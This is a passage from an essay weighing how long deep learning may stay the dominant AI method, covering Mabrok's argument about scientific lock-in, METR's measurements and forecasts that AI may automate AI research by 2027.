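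This disagreement matters for the search for a successor to deep learning. If labor is the main limit on research, AI could examine thousands of neglected ideas that no person has time for. If the main limit is chips for experiments, somebody has to decide which ideas to test, and a company will usually prefer the ones most likely to improve its next model. Small experiments are cheap (LeWorldModel has only 15 million parameters), but a rival to the leading language models would eventually need a large and expensive test.

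*The Non-Optimality of Scientific Knowledge* (Mabrok, 2026) compares science to a hiker who always walks downhill and ends up in the nearest valley, even if there is a deeper one beyond the next ridge. By that argument, deep learning could persist even if a better method exists. But the paper also argues that AI could help science find better methods, because its training data contains abandoned ideas as well as successful ones, and it can connect an old method with a new problem. AI also has no career to protect and hasn't spent years training in one method.

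But Mabrok warns that AI could also become a powerful cause of lock-in, because the more productive it makes research within the existing paradigm, the more researchers give up by leaving. He thinks most scientific uses of AI now have this effect, though he offers no measurements.

His point about careers is less reassuring for AI companies than for science in general. An AI system may have no career tied to the transformer, but the company that assigns its tasks has data centers to pay for. So far, METR's findings fit the entrenchment argument somewhat better, because they measure how quickly Anthropic's models improve and contain no evidence that AI has brought a replacement for deep learning closer.

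AI could both speed up the search for a successor and strengthen deep learning in the meantime. If AI doubled the speed of all research, including work on alternatives, deep learning would go through the same number of improvements before a successor appeared, but in half the time. Alexander's median of sixteen years would become eight. If companies used AI almost entirely to improve their present models, a rival would have to catch up with models that were improving faster. AI could also make switching easier, for example by rewriting the software that ties researchers to GPUs. On balance, AI will probably reduce the number of years deep learning remains dominant, even if it strengthens deep learning's position for now.

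### Transformative AI might come first

All of this may matter little if deep learning soon produces transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Cotra writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence, or AI far more capable than people, within a year. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a similar projection by the writer Benjamin Todd, in which Anthropic's AI leads the company's research by mid-2027 and could be close to fully automating it by the end of that year. Mowshowitz takes these dates seriously but accepts that the estimates could be wrong or that progress could hit bottlenecks.

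By Alexander's rule, deep learning has a 94% chance of going another year without a successor and an 89% chance of going two. If the forecasts that transformative AI will arrive soon are right, the first such systems will almost certainly use deep learning. AI systems could then do most of the work of finding its successor, so the time people took to improve batteries would be a poor guide to how long that search will take.

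If transformative AI is twenty years away, the same rule implies that deep learning is slightly more likely than not to have a successor by then. In that case, safety researchers would have much more reason to prepare for a method nobody has identified yet.
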